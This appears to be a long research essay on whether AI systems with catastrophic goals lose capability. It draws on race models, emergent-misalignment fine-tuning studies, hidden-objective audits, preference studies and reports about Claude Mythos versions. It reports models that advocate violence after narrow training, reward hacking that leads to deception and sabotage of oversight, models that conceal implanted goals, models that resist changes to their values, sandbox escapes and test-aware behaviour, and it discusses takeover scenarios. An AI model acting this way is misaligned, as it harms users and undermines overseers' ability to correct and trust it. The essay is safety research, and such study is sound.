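The risk to humanity depends on whether any dangerous project wins. Suppose nine projects have catastrophic goals that halve their productivity, and a tenth is human-friendly and has no handicap. The friendly project is the most likely single winner, with a chance of about 34%, but there is a 66% chance that one of the dangerous projects wins. An efficiency loss that would make one dangerous system unlikely to win therefore gives much less protection against several, provided that their luck is independent. Copies of one system would tend to have the same luck, so they would add less to the risk.

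### Which rivals the agent has to beat

A goal that makes an agent less efficient puts a project at a competitive disadvantage only if a rival's agent has a better goal. Relative efficiency compares an agent with the best possible agent on the same budget, and it may be that no project has that agent. Suppose the best possible agent would love solving puzzles, but nobody knows how to build it. If every company's training method produces agents that want a high reward, and these are half as capable as the best possible agent, then they all have a relative efficiency of 0.5 and none has a disadvantage against the others.

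In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano judges a system's efficiency only against other systems that people could build "using available technology". By that standard, the reward-seeking agents are fully efficient.

The standard in Carlsmith's report is even lower. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. An AI can do that while still far from the limit of what is possible.

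The threshold τ is the capability an agent needs to overpower people, expressed as a share of the best possible capability. Suppose an agent needs 100 units to overpower people who have no AI to help them. If the best agent that a given budget allows has 125 units, τ is 0.8, and losing a quarter of its capability would leave that agent too weak to win. If better hardware and methods raise the best agent to 1,000 units, τ falls to 0.1, and an agent could lose 90% of its potential capability and still win. A fixed percentage loss therefore protects us less as AI improves, unless our defences improve too.

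Defenses would probably improve, because people would have their own AI systems. If those systems had better goals and no efficiency loss, the dangerous agent's loss would matter again, and so would its share of the world's computers. The critic's claim is most plausible if people control many capable and trustworthy AI systems before a dangerous one appears. But then much of the protection comes from those systems, and the inefficiency of catastrophic goals only adds to it.

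When a dangerous agent faces people without such help, a handicap mostly just delays the danger. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of getting a correct answer from a language model fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold a year on another. An agent that needs twice as much computing as its rival for the same result would become as cheap as the rival is today after about two and a half months at the faster rate, or seven months at the slower one. An agent that needs ten times as much would take about nine months or two years. These prices are for abilities that models already have, so they are only a rough guide to how long a handicap would delay a new and dangerous ability.

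Spending can also make up for inefficiency. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If those rates continued, Anthropic's spending would double relative to OpenAI's in about 2.4 years, which would offset a 50% efficiency loss if output were proportional to spending. Output usually grows more slowly than spending, so offsetting that loss would take longer. Still, differences in budget between leading companies could easily outweigh a loss of 5% or 10%.

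### Long contests and early leads

A lasting efficiency loss matters most when the winner of one round of competition has more to invest in the next. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's economy would multiply an investor's share of influence by 30 to 1,000 every decade. A small investment in unsafe but efficient AI could then grow into a major force in the world unless society stopped it.

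Smaller handicaps also compound, but more slowly. Suppose two groups of AIs start at the same size and reinvest everything, but one grows at 95% of the other's rate. By the time the faster group has grown a thousandfold, the slower one has grown by a factor of 1,000^0.95, or about 700, so it is 71% as large as the faster group. If it grew at half the rate, it would have grown by a factor of only about 32 and be 3% as large. The gap depends on how much growth takes place before the contest ends, and a rapidly growing AI economy could grow a thousandfold in a few years.

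Inefficiency gives little protection against an agent that wins early. Christiano considers a case in which AI goes from unimpressive to radically superhuman within days or weeks, while the rest of the world changes at its usual pace. A system with a tenth of the possible efficiency might then take over in ten weeks instead of one, and the delay would matter only if a competitor were close behind. Christiano thinks such rapid progress is unlikely. He brings it up as a case in which an inefficient but safe AI could succeed, but a dangerous one could succeed in the same way.

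The kind of contest we get may depend on the trade-off between efficiency and flexibility that Millidge describes in *Orthogonality is expensive*. If flexibility reduces efficiency only slightly at the level of ability that AI reaches first, a single general system might dominate. A large reduction might instead produce a huge number of specialised systems, which would make a long contest between many systems more likely and worsen the prospects of a catastrophic goal with a lasting handicap. Millidge doesn't estimate how much efficiency is lost.

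### When the friendly system has the handicap

A human-friendly goal could carry a penalty too, in which case the table gives the friendly project's chances of winning. Yudkowsky had asked about this case. He suggested that an AI that wanted what humans value, with 95% cognitive efficiency and equal technology, shouldn't be at a disadvantage in colonising other galaxies or in a sudden takeover, and should be at little disadvantage in a slower transition. Christiano replied that the loss sounded "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". Taking his other views into account, he put the resulting harm at tenths of a percent, and hoped that even a little international coordination would prevent it.

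A friendly agent could also accept a small loss of efficiency without giving up its goal. Yudkowsky imagines that the agent needs 5% more computing to check that its plans leave room for good lives, which might include making sure that none of its own computations are conscious and suffering. It could avoid the extra computing by building helpers that only hoard resources, but they would never give the resources back, so checking is the better choice by the agent's own standards. This explains why the agent would keep checking, but doesn't help it against a rival that doesn't need to.

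Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe AI, but not a tenfold one. With a small gap, it might be enough for many researchers to prefer projects they think are good for people and for regulators to make unsafe projects slightly harder. With a tenfold gap, governments would have to block something enormously profitable, and he would be surprised if they cooperated well enough to do it. On this view, raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% does much more good than raising it from 0.001% to 1%. The race model gives the same ranking. In a single period, the first improvement raises a safe project's chance from about 1% to 46%, while the second raises it from practically nothing to about one in a million.

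Christiano's biggest practical worry was that people would misjudge how much less effective one approach to AI is than another. He thought a sloppy argument could easily lead them to conclude that it is 10% as effective when the truth is 0.0001%, an error by a factor of 100,000. People could make this error about dangerous systems as well as safe ones. This is partly why he preferred to aim for full efficiency unless it proved impossible, even though he thought society could tolerate a small loss.

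If both kinds of goal carry a penalty, the race depends on the ratio of the capabilities they allow. Suppose a catastrophic goal allows 80% of the best possible capability and a human-friendly one allows 60%. The friendly project then has a 25% handicap against its rival, and its chance of winning a single period is about 38%. We therefore can't tell how reassuring the catastrophic goal's 20% penalty is without also knowing the friendly goal's penalty.

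## What trained models show about competence and goals

Researchers have trained capable models toward objectives no developer would want and tested how much ability the models lost. Others have compared the preferences of weaker and stronger models, which helps show whether goals become more human-like, or more human-friendly, as capability grows. But nobody has built an agent with a catastrophic goal and measured its relative efficiency.

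### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with replies that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

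Whether training on insecure code causes broad misbehaviour depends on why the users in the training data want the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares two training sets with identical insecure code in the replies. In one set, the users explain that they need flawed code for teaching or research, and training on that set doesn't cause broad misbehaviour. So the other set teaches the model more than how to write bad code. The model seems to pick up something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw from a user who trusted it.

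How often the model misbehaves depends heavily on the questions it is asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of bad advice made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the matching good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

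Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by reinforcement learning in o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A reward is a number, so it carries far less information than thousands of written replies. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it that training can draw on.

Other groups have found cleaner versions of emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues note that Turner, Soligo and colleagues needed only a rank-1 adapter to produce it, which is about the smallest change to a network's weights that adapter fine-tuning allows. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that, on 168 prompts unrelated to the training data, 26.8% of answers were misaligned after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports.

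The effect isn't universal, though. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models became clearly misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

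Across their models, size and susceptibility had a correlation of 0.67. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could have missed an effect that appears mainly in much larger models.

### How much competence survives

A model might give dangerous answers simply because it has become worse at everything. To distinguish malice from incompetence, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on two kinds of bad advice, one from an "evil" character and one that was merely wrong. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

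Training on the evil character produced strong misalignment but barely changed the exam scores, while training on incorrect advice lowered the scores and produced almost no misalignment. So in these two models, the loss of ability came with false information rather than malice. GPT-4o did become malicious after training on incorrect advice in OpenAI's experiments, so models differ in how they generalise from it. Exams also test knowledge and short reasoning, and an agent would need much more than these to overpower anyone.

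Domingues and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave them 104 altered models, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, since it would be no surprise if a model that had learned to give bad medical advice gave more of it. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated

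(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, its score would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. Training on the same prompts with good replies gave scores near zero.

They also tested science knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions exactly, and recorded how many answers made sense. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

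| Model | Increase in bad behaviour (1 is the maximum) | Change in capability, percentage points | Change in share of coherent answers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
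| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour became much worse, but it stayed nearly as capable. Ministral-3-14B's results are harder to interpret because it had both the largest increase in bad behaviour and the largest loss of ability, so some of its false answers may come from lost knowledge. Qwen3.8-27B kept all its ability and its good behaviour, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only some of its parts.

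The last column is the best evidence here for the critics. Six of the eight models lost more than ten percentage points of coherence. Domingues and colleagues think this loss is a side effect of fine-tuning, because it doesn't consistently track the increase in bad behaviour. They also exclude incoherent answers from the behaviour scores. But whatever its arithmetic score, a model that is incoherent in an extra quarter of its answers would struggle with a plan of several hundred steps.

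OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning gave similar results. As training went on, the models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned and also more incoherent, so Wang and colleagues studied the latest version in which fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent. Rewarding wrong answers is unusually bad for competence, though, because it trains models to be wrong, whereas an agent that wanted profit would have good reason to get its facts right.

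Millidge argues that efficient agents are hard to redirect because they store behaviour suited to one goal. But language models can be redirected in some ways with little training. A few thousand examples can turn a helpful assistant into a malicious one, and in OpenAI's work about 200 good examples were enough to turn it back. Both kinds of character appear often in human writing, though, so these experiments didn't test whether a model could be redirected as easily to a goal that no writer has ever had.

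All the models were also competent before the harmful training began. Their developers had used enormous amounts of computing power to teach them to predict text and be useful, and the experiments then altered them slightly. This is good evidence that a model can stay competent when its conduct changes. The experiments do not show whether a model could have become equally competent while pursuing a harmful goal from the start, which was the critics' best case in the argument about which rewards can teach general ability.

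Someone could create a catastrophic agent more easily by training a capable model in the ordinary way and then making its goals harmful, by accident or on purpose. So the some-goals claim can hold even if training a model to pursue a harmful goal is a poor way to make it capable.

Results from Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that developers can often teach a model to write insecure code without accidentally making it broadly misaligned. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that showed no significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the skill. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the skill. The broad misalignment therefore came mostly after the narrow skill.

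### Exploited rewards and hidden objectives

Few companies would train a model on deliberately bad advice, but they do misspecify rewards by accident. A model that exploits a misspecified reward also gets better at earning a high score, so it isn't being trained to fail.

Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit its rewards on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. According to Domingues and colleagues, other researchers have found the broader effect, called emergent misalignment. Mia Taylor and colleagues induced it by teaching models to exploit rewards on harmless tasks, and Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found it after models exploited rewards in the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for real products.

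This evidence is more relevant to the likely-goals claim than anything that starts with an evil character. It doesn't establish the claim, because sabotaging a check on one's code is far less extreme than seeking to disempower humanity. But if exploiting rewards did lead to something worse, we would expect to see deception and sabotage of oversight first.

Hidden goals are a harder case. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked directly. Some training methods made the behaviour harder for auditors to find, and extra training to resist questioning made it harder still.

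Concealment is a kind of competence, and these models evidently kept enough of it to make the auditors' work difficult. But implanting a disposition doesn't always work well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its implanted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, which suggests that fine-tuning a model to have a firm and unusual goal might leave it with little more than a tendency.

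### Why bad traits arrive together

Oddly, training a language model to write insecure code can also make it recommend bank robbery. One explanation is that the model has learned to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and this training makes it more like one of the bad ones.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which match ideas people can recognise. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training and changed each one to see what it did. They found ten with a strong effect on misalignment, the strongest of which they named the toxic persona. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. Some of the reasoning models also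 wrote about playing such a part, such as a "bad boy persona".

The characters appear to come from ordinary training text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly involved these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Heylighen had argued that a model learns human values from text because writers propose things that readers will accept. These documents suggest that it learns about villains in the same way.

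This is real evidence for bundling, though not in every model. Most of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models did not consistently become misaligned after training on insecure code. But the models that did become broadly misaligned resembled a recognisable human type more than a kind assistant with one bad habit. A critic who doubts that anyone could give a language model one bizarre goal without changing the rest of its character can fairly cite those cases.

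But the bad traits in the bundle depend more on each other than on competence. The evil character in Su and colleagues' experiment did as well in the exam as the helpful assistant. Bundling would rule out capable agents with catastrophic goals only if adopting an evil character made a model much less capable, and the measured losses in capability are mostly small.

The misaligned behaviours are also fairly loosely linked. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of altered models that had given the same proportion of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the increase in at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.2. So one model might deceive people constantly while another with the same proportion of misaligned answers might mostly discriminate against them.

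Giordani proposes instead that harmful training wears away a model's good behaviour and exposes what was there before. In one test, he compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the original text predictor, the assistant its developers made from it, and a misaligned version of that assistant, produced by training it on insecure code. The assistant gave a very low probability to a reply expressing a wish for the power to kill dangerous humans. The original and misaligned versions gave it much higher probabilities, which were strikingly similar to each other.

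If Giordani is right, the model has lost its restraints without gaining a new goal, which makes the experiments a poorer guide to capable agents that pursue harmful goals. OpenAI's results count somewhat against Giordani's explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training to lose, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The model without safety training had still learned to be a helpful assistant, though, and the bad advice could have eroded that.

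*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful data while rewarding it for preserving its other characters' questionnaire answers. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, this kind of damage couldn't fully explain the change in the assistant.

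According to *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), the theory that training selects a character also doesn't predict how coherent that character will be or whether it explains all of the model's behaviour. A model that recommends robbery in a quarter of its answers and good budgeting in the rest doesn't have a stable commitment to crime.

A model can also give misaligned answers because it is playing a role. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how writing about AI affects the models that learn from it, checked its multiple-choice test on GPT-5.2. When told to be helpful and honest, the model chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time. When asked what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that answer 99% of the time. The second result shows that the model could identify the misaligned answers, but it isn't evidence that the model had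 become misaligned. No such instruction explains the answers of fine-tuned models, but we still can't tell from the answers alone what those models want for its own sake, if they want anything.

### What stronger models prefer

Jessica Taylor argued that low intelligence fits awkwardly with consistent values. There is now some direct evidence for this. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

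Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ).

If the average is 2 for x and 1 for the alternative, and both spreads are 1, the formula predicts that an AI will choose x about 76% of the time. The better such a formula predicts an AI's choices, the more the AI resembles an agent with a stable ranking of outcomes.

A utility function predicted the choices of more capable models better. Those models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

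Stronger models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from much the same text. If so, the convergence comes from the training data rather than from intelligence itself, and models trained on different text might converge on different preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues relied on what models said they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave the choices some consequences by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. When models chose between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67. However, some weaker models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Excluding the models that did this most weakened the correlation for questions to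 −0.60, and a second measure, based on rankings, was no longer statistically significant. For a set of professional tasks, excluding those models left no significant trend.

More consistent preferences make it more natural to speak of a model's goals, but they don't make the goals good.

The evidence is mixed on whether the preferences become more human-like. The models in *AI Revealed Preferences* avoided tedious work, such as converting temperatures, more than creative work of the same length, and the more capable models did so more strongly. This aversion looks very human, and developers are unlikely to have wanted it, since they sell models to do tedious work. But when the models were free to choose what to write about, they mostly wrote contemplative essays on subjects like memory and silence, which few people would do in their free time. Nearly all the models also liked questions that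 resembled those essays. The study had no human participants for comparison, so it doesn't show how closely the models' preferences resemble people's.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to discount future money hyperbolically, as people do, which means that its value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent thinks $1,000 in ten months is worth $500 now. If it discounts exponentially, the value keeps halving every ten months, and $1,000 in five years is worth about $16 now. With a simple hyperbolic curve, it is worth about $143. The hyperbolic agent cares much more about the distant future, so it has more reason to want lasting influence. This human-like trait can therefore make one of the conditions for a catastrophic goal easier to meet.

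The trend toward human-friendly goals is no clearer. More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, though some were exceptions. This is the most reassuring result in the study. Preference for other kinds of power showed no trend with capability. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, especially large ones. That fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, and it would be a problem if those goals needed correcting. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't mean current models actively resist such changes.

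Some of GPT-4o's preferences were alarming. Its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These figures depend on a fitted curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. They also come from questions that allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They are a poor basis for predicting what GPT-4o would do with real lives at stake, but they don't support the idea that a capable model's preferences are decent by default.

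A model with consistent preferences may still fail to pursue them consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, meaning errors that repeat across attempts at a task, and variance, meaning errors that differ between attempts. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the fraction of their error that came from variance. In several of the experiments, this fraction was also larger for more capable models.

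Random blunders can do a lot of damage, but they don't add up to a takeover, which would require many steps in the same direction. So the result is somewhat reassuring about present systems on long tasks. But variance's share of the error can rise even while the total error falls. If a model's squared bias drops from 8 units to 1 and its variance from 2 units to 1, variance goes from 20% of the error to 50%, even though the model has become far more reliable.

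### Misconduct and capability across versions of Claude Mythos

Anthropic has released several versions of its most capable model, Claude Mythos, within a year and tested the conduct of each. If greater capability makes conduct better or worse, conduct should change in that direction from version to version.

In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released. Its June successor, Mythos 5, was more capable and behaved slightly worse, but its system card (the report that accompanies a new model) still described the risk from misalignment as very low (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5.1 was more capable again. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

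Mythos 5.2 followed in November. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged it substantially better than the previous version on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits it with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Fable is the same model with stricter safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Mythos 5.2 moderately more capable than its predecessor and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

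Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that in Anthropic's controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 was better at finding security flaws but less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

A model can become more capable while breaking out of its sandbox less often, which is evidence against any simple law that misconduct grows with capability. It is weak evidence that capability improves conduct, because the versions also differ in their training and conduct seems to have got slightly worse between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Capability kept rising across these versions while conduct sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, which if anything suggests that the developers' choices matter more than capability does, at least over this range.

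Part of the improvement might also not be real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how often Anthropic's models treat a situation as a test and let that affect what they do. In Anthropic's general tests of behaviour, Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

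An invented example shows how much of an improvement such awareness could explain. Suppose an older model breaks the rules in 40% of scenarios and its successor in only 4%. The successor might still break them in 40% of the scenarios it takes to be real, and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it took 43% of the scenarios to be tests, it would break the rules in about 23% overall. Awareness alone would explain the drop to 4% only if the successor took 90% of the scenarios to be tests.

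Awareness in 43% of cases could therefore explain a modest improvement in conduct, but not most of a tenfold improvement. It might also explain none of it, since a model might stay inside its sandbox whether or not anyone is watching. Researchers could test this by reducing the model's awareness and checking whether its conduct changes.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not continue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limit of its assessment that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Carlsmith's point about the billion-dollar cheque also applies, because good behaviour while power is hard to get is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it could easily take power.

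## Whether human-like goals would make a capable system safe

If the critics are right that only agents with certain goals can become highly capable, the risk depends on which goals those are. If they are all human-friendly, meaning that humanity stays alive, free and well off when a capable agent pursues them, the catastrophic-risk argument fails. If they are all about gaining influence, we are worse off than if the critics were wrong, because nobody could build a capable system with better goals.

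Christiano expected something closer to the bad outcome, writing in his comments on Arbital that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news". That fits his expectation that such a failure would be more likely to rule out human values as an AI's goal than to rule out making paperclips. He added that this might make him more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about controlling AI, and that his optimism came from faith in humanity and the AI community.

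Learning that orthogonality is false could raise your estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10% if any goal can go with high capability, zero if only human-friendly goals can, and 50% if only goals about reward or influence can. If you think capability is four times as likely to favour reward and influence as to favour human-friendly goals, then learning that orthogonality is false should raise your estimate from 10% to 40%. It should lower your estimate only if you think the chance that capability favours reward and influence is below 20%.

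### Friendliness, reward and influence

Carlsmith points out that even an AI with perfect long-term goals would have a reason to take over the world, since it could do more good with more power. It would run the world well, but people would no longer be in control. So a goal is human-friendly only if it includes leaving people free to run their own affairs.

An AI that wants only reward might be fairly safe if it is easy to please. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers consider giving such an AI what it wants as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. For example, if it wants its work to get a high score, they can give it that score at almost no cost.

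Suppose an AI cares only about today's score, and its developers promise it 95 points out of 100 for cooperating. If it tries to seize control of the grader, it has a 90% chance of getting 100 points and a 10% chance of getting none, for an average of 90, so it will cooperate. But if it wants a high score every day for the next million years, the promise gives it little reason to cooperate, because the developers can't keep it for that long. The AI would do better to try to seize the grader. The offer also works only while the developers can promise a higher score than anyone who wants the AI to do something harmful.

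Growth in the system's own intelligence or influence is the most worrying of these goals. The 2026 essay that predicts competition between agents will lead to this outcome says that "no love for humans follows". Its author argues that a future without people at its centre need not be worthless, since other minds might also produce understanding and beauty, but someone could accept that and still regard human extinction as a catastrophe.

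### The ordinary mix of human motives

A capable AI might instead want roughly what people want, including friendship, status, comfort, fairness and revenge. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. But it adds that these AIs would need good prosocial motives, and that nobody yet knows how to write code that would produce them.

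Another problem with the argument is that people have achieved what they have among others of roughly equal ability, who could refuse to cooperate or fight back. A superintelligent AI with the same motives would not face these limits.

Thorstad points out that scruples keep most people from robbing banks, let alone trying to rule the world, which suggests that an AI with human motives would be fairly safe. Thorstad admits to bending these scruples occasionally, but not to being willing to abandon them for a great advantage. An AI with the same scruples might cheat a little on a task without being tempted to overthrow a government.

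This is a fair description of most people, but most people never get the chance to rule the world. It would be more reassuring if people kept their scruples as they gained power, which psychologists have tested on a small scale. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 162 students at a Swiss business school, chosen at random as leaders, decided how to divide money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead take 50 more points, which would leave the follower with 60 fewer.

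The experimenters increased some leaders' power by giving them three followers instead of one, or by adding an option to take 150 points at a total cost of 180 to their followers. The estimated chance that a leader would choose a selfish option was:

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra option | 39% | 61% |
| With the extra option | 59% | 78% |

In a second experiment, the participants first said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the experimenters told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. After the first five, a randomly chosen group of leaders gained two more followers, and after the next five they also gained the more selfish option.

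Most leaders had said that a responsible leader wouldn't choose selfishly. Among them, 47% of the low-power leaders never chose selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of the high-power leaders. Leaders who had scored higher on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

The result about honesty is a particular problem for Thorstad's reassurance. If we tested an AI while it had little power, we might correctly conclude that it was more honest than most and still be wrong about how it would respond to having more power.

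These experiments are very different from world domination, though, since the participants were students and the leaders in the second experiment earned about $59 on average. The design also mixes power with other factors. In the second experiment, a leader with three followers could take 50 points and each follower would lose 20, whereas a single follower would have lost all 60. Some leaders may have felt that small losses to several people mattered less than a large loss to one person. The additional option also offered three times as much money, so it increased temptation as well as power. However, a powerful AI would also face bigger temptations and could spread the harm over more people.

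Bendahan and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. A leader who chooses a level of selfishness x gets a total benefit of

U(x) = L + l × x − c × max(x − n, 0).

Here L is the leader's starting money, l is the gain from each unit of selfishness, n is the most selfishness that the social norm allows, and c is the psychological penalty for each unit beyond the norm, which power is supposed to reduce. If l is 5 and c is 6, the leader would lose by going past the norm, so the leader stops there. If power reduces c to 4, the leader gains from every further unit and is as selfish as possible.

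In this model, a modest loss of scruple can take someone from complete restraint to no restraint. Thorstad's description suggests that real scruples work more gradually, and that people feel much worse about a terrible act than about a minor one. Bendahan and colleagues measured what leaders chose but not how bad they felt about it, so we can't tell from the experiments how sharply that feeling increases as acts get worse.

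Mead (2018), in research on power and narcissism, notes that not everyone with power misuses it, and examines testosterone as one trait that may make misuse more likely. In the second experiment, power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone. An AI doesn't have hormones, but a developer who wanted a safe human-like system would still have to copy the motives of the 19% who kept their word, not those of the average leader.

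### How people treat the weak

Our treatment of animals provides evidence on a much larger scale. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people's values will converge, we slaughter around 200 million chickens a day. Hardly anyone hates chickens. Most people like eating them, don't think much about how farms treat them, and have nothing to fear from the birds.

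Forethought contrasts chickens with groups of people who ended their own mistreatment by persuading, protesting and going on strike. If AI did all the work, we would be closer to the chickens' position in that respect, because a strike would achieve nothing and a protest would achieve little against a system that didn't need our approval.

The comparison is imperfect because people care much more about each other than about poultry, and a human-like AI might care about us in the same way. But that would depend on whether it saw us as its own kind. Many people have failed to see other human beings that way, so an AI with ordinary human motives wouldn't necessarily see us that way either.

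Human-like motives might still be much better than the alternatives, because we know more about them. A contribution to the debate over *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that people may vary fairly little in how nice they are, whereas an AI's values could be almost anything. It also points out that we should compare the humans who would take over with the AIs that would, since both probably have worse values than the average human or AI.

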